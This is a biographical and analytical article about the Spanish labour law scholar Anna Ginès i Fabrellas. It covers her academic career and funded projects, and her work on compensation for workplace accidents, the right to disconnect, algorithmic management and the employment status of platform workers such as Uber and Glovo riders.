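# Anna Ginès i Fabrellas: labour law scholar at Esade Law School

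## Education, academic posts and the institute she directs

Anna Ginès i Fabrellas is a Spanish labour law scholar. She is Associate Professor at Esade Law School in Barcelona, part of Universitat Ramon Llull, and directs Esade's Institute for Labor Studies. She first researched compensation for accidents at work, then the legal status of people who find work through digital platforms, and later employers' use of algorithms to manage staff.

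Labour lawyers study algorithms because employers now use software to make some of the decisions that labour law limits. *LABORAlgorithm*, Esade's page on a project that Ginès led, lists hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal as decisions that a company can automate once it has enough data to profile its employees or candidates. A program trained on a company's past hires, most of them men, may rank women lower. A rejected candidate has the same right to equal treatment as she would have against a prejudiced manager, but she will probably never learn how the program ranked her. The labour lawyer Adrián Todolí of the Universitat de València writes in *Riesgos concretos de la IA y posible regulación efectiva* (2025) that discrimination through opaque patterns is hard for its victims to detect and hard to prove. In *Sesgos y discriminación algorítmica* (2024), her slides for a trade union course,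 Ginès opened with the heading "No es ciencia ficción" (it is not science fiction). She contrasted the appeal to companies of quick decisions that pass for mathematically objective with the risks to fundamental rights.

### Some terms of Spanish labour law

Outside the civil service, Spanish law treats most people who work for pay as either employees or self-employed. An employee works under an employer's direction and has labour rights such as a minimum wage, paid holidays and protection against unfair dismissal. A self-employed worker counts as an independent business and mostly lacks those rights. Judges decide which category applies by looking at how the person actually works, whatever the contract calls them.

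The Workers' Statute (*Estatuto de los Trabajadores*), Spain's main labour statute, dates from 1980, and its current consolidated text from 2015. Its first article applies it to people who voluntarily provide paid services on another's account, within the organisation and under the direction of an employer. Almost none of the rest of the statute covers people outside that definition, so disputes about employment status matter a great deal.

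Workers' representatives are the people a company's employees elect to speak for them. Employees elect staff delegates in smaller workplaces and a works council in those with 50 or more employees. The company must inform these representatives about certain matters and consult them on others.

Algorithmic management means using software to recruit, assign, monitor, assess, pay or dismiss workers, wholly or in part. The term therefore covers a program that sorts CVs for a human recruiter as well as an app that assigns deliveries with no human involved.

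### Degrees and posts

Ginès earned degrees in law (2006) and economics (2008) and a doctorate (2011), all at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. These dates come from *Anna Ginès Fabrellas*, a copy of an older Esade biography on Coursalytics, a site that lists business courses. During her doctorate she made research visits to the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Italy (2008), an institute for the law of business and employment relations at Université Paris Ouest (2009) and Cornell Law School in the United States (2010).

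Her thesis dealt with compensation for accidents and illness caused by work. She was already publishing on compensation as a doctoral student. *La compatibilidad entre la indemnización por resolución de contrato laboral* (Ginès i Fabrellas, 2008) commented on a Supreme Court judgment issued four months earlier. The thesis won the fifth edition of the law department's extraordinary doctoral prize, an honorific award within the university. For the nineteenth edition, Universitat Pompeu Fabra (2026) named a jury of four professors from the department and one from outside, though the procedure may have been different in her year.

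The older Esade biography gives the Spanish name of Ginès's doctorate, *Doctorado en Derecho Patrimonial*. Red Leonardo, the BBVA Foundation's network of grant holders, calls it a PhD in "Property Law", but that translation is too narrow. According to the web page of Universitat Pompeu Fabra's research group in the field, the *Grup de Recerca en Dret Patrimonial*, patrimonial law covers contracts and other obligations, property rights, and tort law, which decides when someone must pay for harming another person. Her thesis was about injured workers, and compensation for accidents at work falls under tort law. The group also puts special emphasis on comparative law and on law and economics, both of which the older biography lists among Ginès's interests. The doctorate's name therefore most likely reflects a broad doctoral field in private law rather than a change of subject.

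She stayed at Pompeu Fabra for some years after her doctorate. In 2013 she became an editor of *IUSLabor*, an online labour law journal with many contributors from outside Spain. In the spring of 2014 she held a fixed-term assistant professorship that requires a doctorate (*profesora ayudante doctora*). She used that title when she signed *Responsabilidades en materia de seguridad y salud laboral en el ordenamiento jurídico* (2014), an overview of employers' liability for safety failures written with Manuel Luque Parra, a labour lawyer at the same university. Luque Parra later joined both of her large projects on digital work.

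By January 2016 she had moved to Esade, where she was at first an assistant professor, according to Red Leonardo. By 2021 she was *Profesora Titular de Derecho del Trabajo*, a rank Esade translates as Associate Professor. She used that title to sign *El derecho a conocer el algoritmo* (2021), a journal editorial about the Rider Law, the Spanish reform of that year that presumes delivery riders to be employees and gives workers' representatives information about algorithms. She still held that rank in September 2025. The trade union slides of November 2024 use the Spanish title, and Esade's *DigitalWORK*, dated 17 September 2025, uses the English one.

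Esade lists her as director of the Institute for Labor Studies but gives no starting date. She held the post by September 2025 at the latest, and probably well before. She was principal investigator (the researcher responsible for a grant) of the institute's research-group funding from January 2017, but that role does not require being the institute's director.

### The Institute for Labor Studies

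The institute, *Institut d'Estudis Laborals* in Catalan, is a labour law research group that also runs teaching and public activities. Esade's *Our team* lists seven faculty members. Ginès, Salvador del Rey, Marc Garcia and Enric Bartlett belong to Esade's law department, and Conxita Folguera to its department of people management. Raquel Serrano Olivares teaches at the Universitat de Barcelona and Matteo Avogaro at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. Esade also lists two doctoral candidates in labour law, Sergi Gálvez and Juan Peña, and Peña has since earned a doctorate in law.

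AGAUR, the Catalan government's agency for university and research grants, helped fund the institute as a research group from January 2017 to September 2021, with Ginès leading a team of five, according to Esade's *Competitive Projects*. A second period of support ran from January 2022 to June 2025. By then the group had eleven members, according to her Universitat Ramon Llull research profile.

Much of the institute's output is for non-academics. Esade's *Outreach* includes 130 questions and answers on the labour measures Spain adopted during the Covid-19 pandemic, and short articles on reducing working hours, precarious work and whether delivery riders have a right to know the algorithm. The institute's scholarly work also extends beyond platforms and algorithms. Ginès's entries in Esade's *Publications*, the institute's list for 2016 to 2024, include a chapter on employers' responsibility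 for preventing sexual harassment (2018), an article on recording working time (2020), a book on the health and safety of home workers (2021) and an article on the right to disconnect from work devices (2023). She wrote the 2023 article with Peña, who also contributed to the 2020 and 2021 works.

These titles show that she kept writing about health and safety after she took up technology, so her change of subject looks less abrupt. The article on disconnecting treats the use of technology as a source of occupational risk, a term from her earliest work.

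### Funded projects

Her first grant on digital work came from the BBVA Foundation, the research and cultural foundation of the Spanish bank BBVA, under its scheme for individual researchers and cultural creators. It ran from September 2016 to March 2018. The subject was three forms of work that Spanish labour law had not yet addressed:

- crowdsourcing, in which a company offers tasks online to an open crowd of people;
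- on-demand hiring, in which a company takes someone on for a single job as the order comes in;
- zero-hour contracts, in which the employer guarantees no minimum hours or pay and calls on the worker only when there is demand.

Ginès proposed to weigh the economic advantages and drawbacks of these arrangements, examine how they fitted into Spanish labour law, and draft proposals for protecting the workers. Before the grant began, she was already writing about platform work (paid work that comes through an app or website, such as food delivery, cleaning or small online tasks). Her first article on it, with Gálvez, appeared in 2016.

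LABORAlgorithm followed, with Ginès as principal investigator. It ran from January 2019 to December 2022 and was funded by the Spanish science ministry under the reference PGC2018-100918-A-100. Its full title describes a study of the "legal treatment" of big data, artificial intelligence and algorithms used for profiling and automated decisions at work. Profiling here means collecting data on workers' skills, characteristics or performance and using the data to sort them or make predictions about them. The team of ten was large for a legal project, and not all its members were lawyers. Esteve Almirall works on operations and data science, and David Murillo on social sciences and business ethics. The labour lawyers included del Rey, Luque Parra, Serrano Olivares and Avogaro.

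Ginès and her colleagues set out to determine when existing law allows an employer to profile workers or automate a decision, by what procedure, and with what duties. They started from two legal limits. One is the right to equality, which an employer can violate by feeding a biased variable into an algorithm. The other is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives individuals rights over the processing of their data and restricts automated decisions about them. They added duties to be transparent, to negotiate with workers and to take responsibility for the outcome. The project also produced webinars on auditing code for discrimination, on privacy, on health and safety, and on the EU's proposed regulation of artificial intelligence.

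The overlapping EQUAL4EUROPE project ran from January 2020 to December 2023. Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, funded it under grant agreement 872499. Esade coordinated the project, with Ginès as principal investigator and Avogaro, Peña and Victoria Cochrane on the Esade team. The consortium consisted of an accreditation organisation, a consultancy and six research institutions in the arts, humanities, medicine, social sciences, business and law.

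Each of the six institutions assessed its situation and identified its main problems. It then wrote and carried out a gender equality plan, using a method from the European Institute for Gender Equality, and monitored the effects. The plans were meant to remove barriers to hiring, keeping and promoting women researchers, correct gender imbalances in decision-making, and include gender in the content of research and innovation. The partners also wanted to build a network of gender equality officers and find out whether business school accreditation could include equality standards. Ginès and Avogaro wrote up the lessons in a 22-page text on best practice, dated January 2024. The project was not labour law scholarship in the narrow sense, but she also worries about algorithms causing unequal hiring and promotion.

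Her current large project is DigitalWORK ("Fair, equitable and transparent digitalization of work"), which she leads with Serrano Olivares. It runs from September 2024 to August 2027 on Spanish state funding (reference PID2023-146944NB-I00). Esade's *DigitalWORK* lists eleven researchers from four universities in or around Barcelona. Most of them had worked on LABORAlgorithm. The newcomers are Folguera and two more labour lawyers, Francisco Andrés Valle Muñoz of Pompeu Fabra and Xavier Solà Monells of the Universitat Autònoma.

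DigitalWORK has a wider scope than LABORAlgorithm. Ginès and Serrano Olivares are concerned with broken-up working time, unpaid work, uncertain conditions, surveillance through tracking technology and overlapping forms of discrimination. They also argue that digital work isolates workers and so weakens their collective bargaining power. LABORAlgorithm examined how automated decisions could comply with existing rules, whereas DigitalWORK starts from the view that those rules are fragmented and limited, because they grew out of data protection and few are specific to labour. The project is meant to produce legal proposals and practical guidelines.

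The only output listed so far on Esade's page for the project is the September 2025 piece in which its two leaders present it. In the meantime, Ginès has published other work on the same subject, including a chapter of about fifty pages on artificial intelligence in staff selection, in a treatise that del Rey edited, published in October 2025. From September to December 2025 she also held a small internal grant from Universitat Ramon Llull, AUDITalgoritmes, to work on algorithmic audits and a proposal for regulating algorithmic systems at work.

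## Compensation for accidents and illness caused by work

A Spanish worker hurt through an employer's fault may be able to claim social security benefits, an addition to those benefits, damages, and compensation for leaving the job. Ginès's early research examined whether the worker can combine these payments or whether the first already covers the harm. Her 2008 comment addressed that question in the case of a municipal librarian.

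### The librarian's two harms

The librarian was the only employee of the public library in Alegría-Dulantzi, a small town in the Basque Country. She had received threats at work, and on 13 January 2004 someone sexually assaulted her there. She went on sick leave with acute stress. The town council then hired security guards from February to July but did not renew the service, although the trade union ELA had asked it to. On 30 November an attacker hit her with a pellet, and she went on sick leave again, this time with post-traumatic stress.

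She sued to end her contract under article 50 of the Workers' Statute, which allows an employee to leave with compensation after a serious breach by the employer. The compensation is the same as for unfair dismissal under article 56, which at the time was 45 days' pay for each year of service, up to 42 months' pay (a 2012 reform cut it to 33 days and 24 months). It depends only on pay and length of service, so someone who leaves with post-traumatic stress gets the same as a colleague who leaves unharmed over unpaid wages. The librarian therefore also sought damages under the Civil Code's general rule on breach of contract, arguing that the council had violated her fundamental right to life and physical integrity.

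A labour court in Vitoria rejected her claim in 2005. In 2006 the Basque High Court let her end her contract and receive the fixed sum, but refused anything more because she had sued to end the contract and had not used the procedure for protecting fundamental rights.

Her appeal reached the Supreme Court while the Court was changing its position. In 1997 it had held that article 50 was the labour-law version of a Civil Code rule that lets one party end a contract when the other fails to perform it. The general rule applies only where no specific one exists, and the Workers' Statute has a specific rule that sets a fixed sum, so judges could not assess further damage. The Court applied this in 2004 to a worker in a very similar position, who had not expressly asked for protection of a fundamental right. According to a dissenting opinion in that case, the fixed sum compensates only for the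 lost job and not for psychological harm.

On 20 September 2007 the Court accepted that reasoning in the librarian's case. It found nothing in the law on labour procedure that limited her to the fixed sum, and it had already allowed both payments in related cases in 2005 and 2006. It also distinguished the loss of her job, which the fixed sum covered, from the distress and other non-financial injury (*daño moral*, or moral harm) she had suffered through the breach of a fundamental right.

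Ginès i Fabrellas welcomed the change but thought it did not go far enough, because the Court still allowed extra damages only when the employer had breached a fundamental right. In a February 2007 judgment, the Court had reasoned that for any other serious breach, the fixed sum fully satisfies the worker's interest, and that a specific labour rule should stop workers from seeking further compensation under civil law.

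She called this criterion unacceptable from the point of view of repairing harm. Following a dissent by the judges Aurelio Desdentado Bonete and Jesús Gullón Rodríguez in a 2006 case, she argued that harm is a physical or psychological fact. A worker who falls ill because a manager humiliated them is equally ill whether a lawyer classes the humiliation as a constitutional violation or as a breach of contract. If the conduct was unlawful and the harm is proven, the worker should receive damages. The Court had said that a breach of a fundamental right does not necessarily cause compensable harm, and she was surprised that it did not also conclude, conversely, that moral harm can have other causes. The second statement does not strictly follow from the first, but it is true, and her main argument does not depend on the inference.

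The fixed sum does have one advantage for workers, who get it without proving any loss. That is a reason not to reassess the value of the lost job in every case, but it doesn't justify treating the same sum as compensation for a psychological injury that nobody considered when calculating it.

The law has since confirmed the 2007 position without going as far as Ginès wanted. Article 183 of the 2011 act on the labour courts (Law 36/2011) allows workers to receive damages for breach of a fundamental right in addition to compensation for the end of the contract, but it contains no equivalent rule for ordinary breaches. The Supreme Court has also continued to defend fixed sums. It held in December 2024, under a convention of the International Labour Organization, and in July 2025, under the European Social Charter, that judges cannot raise the statutory compensation for unfair dismissal to fit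 the circumstances of a case. Those two judgments concern compensation for the lost job, not her argument about separate injuries, but they make a general right to extra damages seem unlikely.

### How the Court arrived at €6,194

Moral harm has no market price, so it is difficult to value. Ginès, who was completing her economics degree that year, explained that the same money brings a victim less utility, the economist's word for well-being, after a serious injury than before, so no payment fully restores the earlier position. A judge can choose a figure freely or take one from an official scale. In July 2007 the Supreme Court had allowed labour judges to use the scale for traffic accident victims as a guide, provided they explained what each amount was for.

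The Court calculated the librarian's compensation by multiplying her days of sick leave by the scale's daily rate for people unable to work because of an injury, about €45.81. The result was €6,194, which corresponds to roughly 135 days.

Ginès noticed that a phrase in brackets in the traffic scale includes moral harm in the basic daily rate. The rate presumably covers other personal harm too, yet the Court was compensating the librarian for moral harm alone, so the librarian may have received too much. Ginès did not blame the judges, and attributed the possible excess to the approximation involved in using any such scale. The judges had refused a further amount for the period after the sick leave because the librarian had not proved any harm in that period, and Ginès thought it sensible to link the distress to the time off work.

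Her remark is about the make-up of the daily rate and doesn't imply that €6,194 was generous for two assaults. Counting days of sick leave leaves out what happened to the victim and any distress that continued after she was fit to work. The 2011 act later eased the problem of proof by requiring judges to estimate the damage when its exact amount would be too difficult or costly to prove. In fundamental rights cases, they now often use the scale of administrative fines for employers as a guide.

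### The thesis and the books of 2012

Ginès published two books in 2012, the year after her doctorate. *Instrumentos de compensación del daño derivado de accidente de trabajo y enfermedad profesional* deals with the means of compensating injured or sick workers. It is probably the published version of her thesis, since its title closely matches the thesis's subject. *Prestaciones de la Seguridad Social por contingencias profesionales* covers social security benefits for work accidents and occupational diseases.

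In 2017 she returned to the subject of the librarian's case with a chapter of nearly sixty pages on moral harm from accidents and illness at work.

### What one accident can cost an employer

Ginès and Luque Parra set out the whole system in a 2014 overview for the *Revista Internacional y Comparada de Relaciones Laborales y Derecho del Empleo*, a journal from ADAPT, an Italian labour research association. They imagined an accident caused by a breach of safety rules and listed the consequences the employer could face. The table gives the rules as they stood in 2014 and the main changes since.

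| Consequence | Must someone be hurt? | Rule in 2014 | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal penalty | No, serious danger is enough | Criminal Code, articles 316 and 317 | Same articles |
| Administrative fine | No | €40 to €819,780 | €45 to €983,736 since October 2021 |
| Benefit surcharge | Yes | General Social Security Act, article 123: 30% to 50% | Article 164 of the 2015 text, same percentages |
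| Civil damages | Yes | Civil Code, articles 1101 and 1902 | Same articles |

Criminal law is for the worst cases. A person with a legal duty to provide safety measures commits an offence if their failure to provide them puts workers in serious danger. The prison term is six months to three years for intentional offences and three to six months for grossly negligent ones. If a worker is injured or dies, the general offences of causing injury or homicide may also apply. The person responsible is usually the employer but can be a safety technician. Ginès and Luque Parra thought that, in an extreme case, an ordinary worker could also be responsible for deliberately keeping quiet about a grave risk that then killed a colleague.

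Fines require less, because most courts uphold them without asking whether the employer acted intentionally or negligently. The labour inspectorate normally proposes them, and missing the deadline for a safety audit is enough to incur one. Public administrations, however, receive orders to correct breaches affecting their civilian staff instead of fines, and the two authors suggested that this might help explain why prevention there is poor. The librarian's employer, a town council, would probably have benefited from this exemption.

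Ginès and Luque Parra described all these consequences as cumulative. But Spanish law forbids punishing the same person twice for the same facts on the same grounds, so a fine and a criminal conviction occur together mainly when the company pays the fine and a court convicts one of its managers.

An injured worker receives social security benefits whether or not anyone was at fault. If the employer's breach of safety rules caused the injury, the authorities add a benefit surcharge (*recargo de prestaciones*) of 30% to 50%, depending on how serious the breach was, and charge it to the employer. For example, a worker with a benefit of €1,000 a month would receive an extra €300 to €500 a month. Over ten years at the same benefit, the employer would owe between €36,000 and €60,000.

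The surcharge goes to the worker, like compensation, but an administrative authority imposes it, like a fine. Because it is partly a penalty, an employer can't insure against it, and social security law voids any contract to cover or transfer it. Insurance suits a payment that only compensates, since the victim gets the money whoever provides it, but a penalty loses much of its force if the offender pays only a premium.

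Ginès and Luque Parra argued that the authorities should impose the surcharge only where negligence led to the breach, because it is partly a punishment and the employer cannot insure against it. Without that condition, a company that had taken reasonable care could still be penalised.

Courts were often stricter with employers. According to the ADAPT article, many judges inferred from the accident itself that the employer had broken at least its general duty to protect workers, and they usually refused the surcharge only when the worker had been reckless. Ginès and Luque Parra based this on their analysis of case law from 2013, which they had published with a foundation for accident prevention and Foment del Treball, the Catalan employers' association. Employers had an interest in the argument, but a bigger difficulty for it is article 96 of the 2011 act on the labour courts. Under that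 article, an employer in a work accident case must prove that it took the necessary precautions, and it cannot use the worker's ordinary carelessness as a defence. An employer can still avoid liability by showing that it did everything required, but the statute gave considerable support to the judges whom Ginès and Luque Parra called very protective.

A company that never hired the injured person can also have to pay the surcharge. If a contractor's employee has an accident on the client company's premises, the client may have to pay jointly with the contractor. If the injured person is a temporary agency worker, the company that uses the worker is mainly responsible.

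Civil damages are meant to cover any harm that remains uncompensated. The worker can sue the employer for breach of contract and, under the separate rules for parties with no contract between them, an outside safety firm whose negligence contributed to the harm. Since December 2011 the labour courts have heard all these claims, ending a long dispute with the civil courts over who should decide them. Ginès and Luque Parra wrote that a worker can claim damages when benefits and the surcharge together do not cover the harm. The Supreme Court has been more generous. It refuses to subtract the surcharge from the damages because that would defeat the surcharge's purpose as a punishment, so a worker can receive more than the value of the harm.

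A worker can get damages after an accident by proving fault and harm, without showing a breach of a fundamental right. This makes the limit in the librarian's case look even odder, because a worker who resigns over the employer's breach must also show a constitutional violation to get more than the fixed sum.

### Harassment, telework and the right to disconnect

Ginès later extended this work to sexual and sex-based harassment. Her 2018 chapter on the subject, more than seventy pages long, covers what employers must do to prevent harassment under Spain's 2007 equality law and when they are liable for it.

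The pandemic then moved much office work into people's homes. In *Teletrabajo. Estudio jurídico desde la perspectiva de la seguridad y salud laboral*, Ginès i Fabrellas, Luque Parra and Peña Moncho (2021) examine how the same surcharge, damages, fines and criminal penalties apply to remote work. The old rules are awkward to apply in a home. Spanish law presumes that an injury at the time and place of work is a work accident, but a teleworker's home is a workplace for only part of the day. The employer must also assess the risks of a home it cannot enter without permission. Ginès i Fabrellas and her co-authors strongly criticise how much weight liability rules give to whether the company knew about online harassment. Their objection has some force for remote work, where a company can easily fail to notice harassment.

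They also cite survey figures from April to July 2020, when about 25% of Europeans who worked only from home said they regularly worked in their free time, compared with 6% of those who worked only on their employer's premises. They point out that lockdowns and school closures make these months a poor guide to ordinary telework.

Long hours of this kind led to the subject of her 2023 article with Juan Peña, the right to disconnect from digital devices outside working time. A Spanish law of 2018 gives employees this right. Velasco Portero (2023), in *Derecho a la desconexión digital*, places Spain among the first countries to legislate on it and notes that the European Union then had no binding rule. The Spanish law does not specify what the employer has to do. The labour lawyer Francisco Trujillo Pons interprets it as allowing a company to send a message at ten at night and the employee to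 ignore it.

Ginès i Fabrellas and Peña Moncho (2023), in *Derecho a la desconexión y prevención de riesgos laborales*, argue that the right to disconnect requires companies to prevent work messages from interrupting workers' rest, because the right exists to protect rest and only the employer can stop managers, colleagues and clients from interrupting it. Their best evidence is Spain's 2021 law on remote work, under which guaranteeing disconnection involves limiting the company's use of communication technology during rest periods. That wording is hard to reconcile with a right merely to ignore calls. They also cite a March 2022 judgment in which the National Court (*Audiencia Nacional*) struck down a telework clause that let the employer suspend the right for urgent business reasons, holding that an employer cannot set such limits alone.

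If disconnection is a duty, it belongs with the employer's other safety duties, and the two authors connect it to specific risks:

- eye strain and muscular disorders from screens and unsuitable furniture;
- stress and burnout from long hours and constant availability;
- isolation, which can contribute to depression;
- "technostress", which includes the strain of keeping up with new systems and of handling too much information;
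- online harassment, which can reach the victim at any hour and is hard to erase.

A company could block email after hours, keep devices on its premises or display a warning when someone works too long. Ginès and Peña want the measures to fit the job, with especially careful ones for "intense" telework, which they define as more than 70% of working hours done remotely. They add that senior managers have the right to disconnect, even though the rules on recording working time exclude them. They make a legal argument and do not measure whether companies with such policies have healthier staff. The labour lawyer Gala Durán (2024), in *Análisis de la problemática del teletrabajo desde la perspectiva de la prevención*, also finds Spanish law inadequate for the specific risks of moving work into the home.

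Ginès i Fabrellas and Peña Moncho count among the causes of stress the "digital whip", the pressure workers feel when an employer uses technology to monitor and assess their performance. They treat this pressure as a health risk that the employer has a duty to prevent, in addition to any intrusion on privacy.

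## Whether platform workers are employees

In 2014 an Uber driver in Barcelona used his own car, paid for his own petrol and could stay at home whenever he liked. Uber classed him as self-employed, so he had none of an employee's rights. In *Sharing economy vs. uber economy y las fronteras del Derecho del Trabajo*, Ginès i Fabrellas and Gálvez Duran (2016) asked whether such work had moved outside labour law or whether the ordinary definition of an employee still covered the people doing it.

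### Uber and the ordinary definition

Self-employed people also work voluntarily and for money, so disputes are about the other two conditions in the Workers' Statute, working on another's account and under another's direction. People work on another's account (*ajenidad*) when someone else takes the profits and bears the risk of the business. They work under another's direction (*dependencia*) when they belong to an organisation that someone else runs. The Supreme Court had long accepted that employees could have a great deal of freedom over their hours, so Uber's flexible hours did not settle whether its drivers were employees.

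Much of the evidence came from a March 2015 report by the Catalan labour inspectorate. Uber paid Barcelona drivers €100 for being connected to the app for 15 hours in a week, regardless of how many trips they made, and an extra €15 per trip during the Primavera Sound music festival. To qualify for some bonuses, drivers had to connect for at least two hours on both Friday and Saturday nights and accept more than 80% of the trips offered. They also needed an average customer rating of at least 4.5 out of 5. Uber's advice on clean cars and polite conversation was formally optional, but drivers who ignored it risked bad ratings, and Uber could remove badly rated drivers from the app.

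Ginès i Fabrellas and Gálvez Duran concluded that the drivers worked under Uber's direction. The drivers also worked on Uber's account, because Uber set the fares, collected the money and forbade them to arrange trips with its customers outside the app. The car was a minor asset compared with the app.

By contrast, the two authors did not class drivers on BlaBlaCar, a site for sharing long car journeys, as employees. The drivers set the price and conditions themselves, would have made the journey anyway and could only recover their costs. Applying the same test to Workaway, the two authors classed travellers who work for a host in exchange for bed and board as the host's employees. The site recommended that they work about five hours a day, five days a week, on tasks the host had set.

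They thought a platform had only two options. It could put people in contact, or it could sell a service of its own, but keeping the quality of that service consistent would take so many instructions and checks that the workers would be its employees. Franchising complicates this argument, since franchisors also impose detailed standards on independent businesses. But a franchisee usually has its own premises, staff and customers, and an Uber driver had none of these.

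### Online tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk

Later in 2016, with the BBVA grant, Ginès turned to work done entirely online. *Crowdsourcing sites y nuevas formas de trabajo* (Ginès i Fabrellas, 2016) examines Mechanical Turk, a site Amazon launched in 2005. Companies post small tasks there, such as describing an image or checking data, and most tasks take between a minute and an hour. A company that needs a translation can split the text into sentences and give each one to a different person. The workers, known as turkers, choose tasks without knowing who the client is, and a dissatisfied client can refuse to pay.

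She first asked whether Amazon only provided the technology or also intervened in the service, and then whether the turkers met the definition of an employee. Amazon set the terms of participation, banned contact outside the site and could exclude people who broke the rules. She considered the most important sign of subordination to be Amazon's use of past ratings to filter the tasks each turker could see. She argued that ratings are compatible with self-employment when they only help clients choose, but that Amazon was using them to distribute work. She concluded that Amazon employed the turkers.

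The case against Amazon is weaker than the one against Uber. The client, not Amazon, sets the price of each task and decides whether the result is good enough. Clients can also choose the qualifications they require, so they do some of the filtering. Ginès also relied on two Californian decisions about Uber. In one, the state's Labor Commission found that a driver was an employee. She cited the other as a finding of employment too, but the federal court had only refused to decide the case in Uber's favour without a trial.

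### A rider who may refuse orders

*Diez retos del trabajo en plataformas digitales para el ordenamiento jurídico-laboral español* (Ginès i Fabrellas, 2018) set out ten challenges that platform work posed for Spanish labour law. It drew on a December 2017 report by labour inspectors in Valencia about the food delivery company Deliveroo. Riders told the company when they were available for the lunch, afternoon and dinner shifts, but Deliveroo made the final decision on who worked them. The inspectors found that Deliveroo had expelled riders who did not connect during their shifts.

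Other apps formally gave riders more freedom. *El tiempo de trabajo en plataformas*, Ginès's 2021 article in the law journal Labos, describes systems that give the best work to people who connect for longer, work at busy times and refuse few orders. Even if a rider on such an app may refuse any order, refusing many can leave her with worse work.

1. On Friday evening she turns down four long trips, and on Saturday she doesn't connect. The app records this and lowers her score.
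2. The app opens the next week's slots to riders with high scores first. When her turn comes, the weekend dinners have gone and only quiet afternoons are left.
3. She gets few orders in those afternoons and earns less. She also has little chance to recover, because the score rewards work at busy times.
4. The following week she accepts every order and connects whenever the app wants more riders.

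The company has decided which behaviour counts, measured it and made the worker's future income depend on it, even though nobody has ordered her to work on Saturday. A manager who draws up a rota, watches who turns up and gives the bad shifts to unreliable staff does much the same, so Ginès calls the system subordination. In *Diez retos* she argued that the legal idea of direction should include indirect control through incentives, expectations and "recommendations". She insisted that this did not dilute the requirement, because the company's power was real.

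The argument applies best to riders who depend on the income, and Ginès accepts that they face the most pressure. A student who delivers for pocket money can ignore the score. Incentives are also common between independent businesses. A wholesaler, for example, may keep its best contracts for reliable suppliers. The scores are therefore not enough to show that riders are employees without the other half of the definition, work on another's account.

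For that half, Ginès gave most weight to control of the market. She took the idea from Manuel Ramón Alarcón Caracuel, a labour lawyer and later a Supreme Court judge, who predicted in 1986 that direction would become a less useful test as companies spread production among outside workers. He wrote that controlling the market mattered, rather than owning factories. On a delivery app, the company sets the prices, finds the customers and owns the brand, and Ginès added that it also owns the data. The rider can't build up a business of her own and can do little to earn more except work more hours.

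### The platforms' case and the alternatives

Platforms had serious arguments for self-employment, which Ginès set out at some length in an article in Labos. Riders provided the bicycle and phone, paid their own costs and earned money per delivery. At Glovo, a Barcelona delivery company, they were liable to the customer for lost or damaged goods. They could choose their route and work for competitors. Above all, they decided whether to connect, for how long and which orders to take. The Madrid High Court accepted these arguments in September 2019 and held that a Glovo rider was self-employed. Ginès conceded that freedom over the amount of work and the right to refuse it are typical of self-employment, at least when considered separately.

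Adrián Todolí Signes, in *La regulación especial del trabajo en la Gig economy*, also doubted that the traditional definition suited these workers. Companies used to train staff, instruct them and pay supervisors to watch them. A platform has less need to direct the work because it can rely on customers to monitor workers and remove those with poor ratings. He recognised that this could increase monitoring, because customers see the whole service and the company doesn't have to pay them to supervise. But he thought that people who choose when and how much to work might need different protection than ordinary employees do.

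His solution, which Ginès summarised in *Diez retos*, was a special employment relationship in which workers would set their own hours. Spanish law already has special regimes for some employees, such as domestic workers and senior managers. Under his proposal, platform workers would remain employees, with rules adapted to their freedom.

Other lawyers wanted a third category between employee and self-employed. Britain has one, called "worker", which carries rights such as the minimum wage and paid holidays but no protection against unfair dismissal. A London tribunal ruled in 2016 that Uber drivers were workers in this sense, and the UK Supreme Court agreed in 2021. A French law of 2016 left platform workers self-employed but gave them some rights to accident cover, training and collective action.

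Ginès i Fabrellas rejected a third category between employee and self-employed because she thought platform workers already met the definition of an employee. She also thought a cheaper category would reward companies for misusing self-employment and encourage others to outsource work through platforms. The British drivers gained rights from the intermediate category, but they had previously been treated as having almost none. In Spain, if Ginès was right about the existing definition, the same category would have taken rights away from people who were legally employees.

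Ginès wanted to widen labour law by making economic dependence the test instead of direction. The law would then also cover workers who follow nobody's directions but have no business of their own, because another company owns the data, the brand and the access to customers. Technology might one day produce such workers. She and Gálvez had similarly suggested in 2016 that working on another's account might one day be enough for labour law to apply.

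The proposal would take some workers out of an existing Spanish legal category. Since 2007 the law has recognised economically dependent self-employed workers, who earn at least 75% of their income from one client and have limited rights over hours and termination. Ginès's description is narrower in one respect, since a consultant with a single large client may still own the tools of the trade and be free to find other clients, and so fall outside it. A legislator would have to decide where to draw that line, and *Diez retos* lists the signs to look for but sets no threshold.

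### The Supreme Court ruling of 2020

On 25 September 2020 the full labour chamber of the Supreme Court overturned the Madrid judgment and ruled that the Glovo rider was an employee. The Court found that riders who used their freedom not to be available at busy times lost points and, with them, the prospect of future orders, which it said "amounts to losing employment and pay". It also treated satellite tracking of riders as a relevant sign of dependence, because the company could check on their work in real time.

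The Court held that Glovo ran the business because it made the commercial decisions and owned the platform, and that a motorcycle and a phone were minor tools by comparison. Ginès and Gálvez had made much the same argument about Uber drivers and their cars four years earlier. They were far from the only ones to argue this, and several regional high courts had found in favour of riders before the Court ruled.

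The judgment settled the status of one rider and guided the lower courts, but other riders still had to rely on inspectors or sue. Glovo said it would keep its model until the law changed.

### Zero-hour contracts and unpaid waiting

Employee status would not by itself guarantee a rider any work. Ginès and Gálvez addressed this problem as early as 2016, when they advised against introducing zero-hour contracts in Spain. In case the legislator did so anyway, they suggested safeguards such as a cap on the number of these contracts and priority for workers on them when a full-time job became vacant. In a 2019 article, *The zero-hour contract in platform work*, Ginès examined whether the law should ban such contracts or embrace them.

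Spanish law doesn't expressly ban zero-hour contracts, but Ginès considers them unlawful because the Workers' Statute requires the parties to fix the working hours and limits overtime to 80 hours a year. The lawyer Rubén Agote, who disagreed with her about platforms, used the same rule to argue that people who can switch the job on and off at will aren't employees, since no Spanish employee can do that. This inference is risky because it would let a company avoid labour law by offering terms that labour law forbids. But Agote identified a real difference, since on a platform either the worker or the company can decide that there will be no work that day.

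In *Diez retos*, Ginès proposed three minimum terms: basic pay that does not depend on the number of orders, minimum and maximum hours, and pay for waiting time. She thought the part-time contract could set these hours, although she considered it too flexible already. A rider with a contract for 20 hours a week could agree to work up to 6 more when demand rose, or up to 12 if the collective agreement allowed it.

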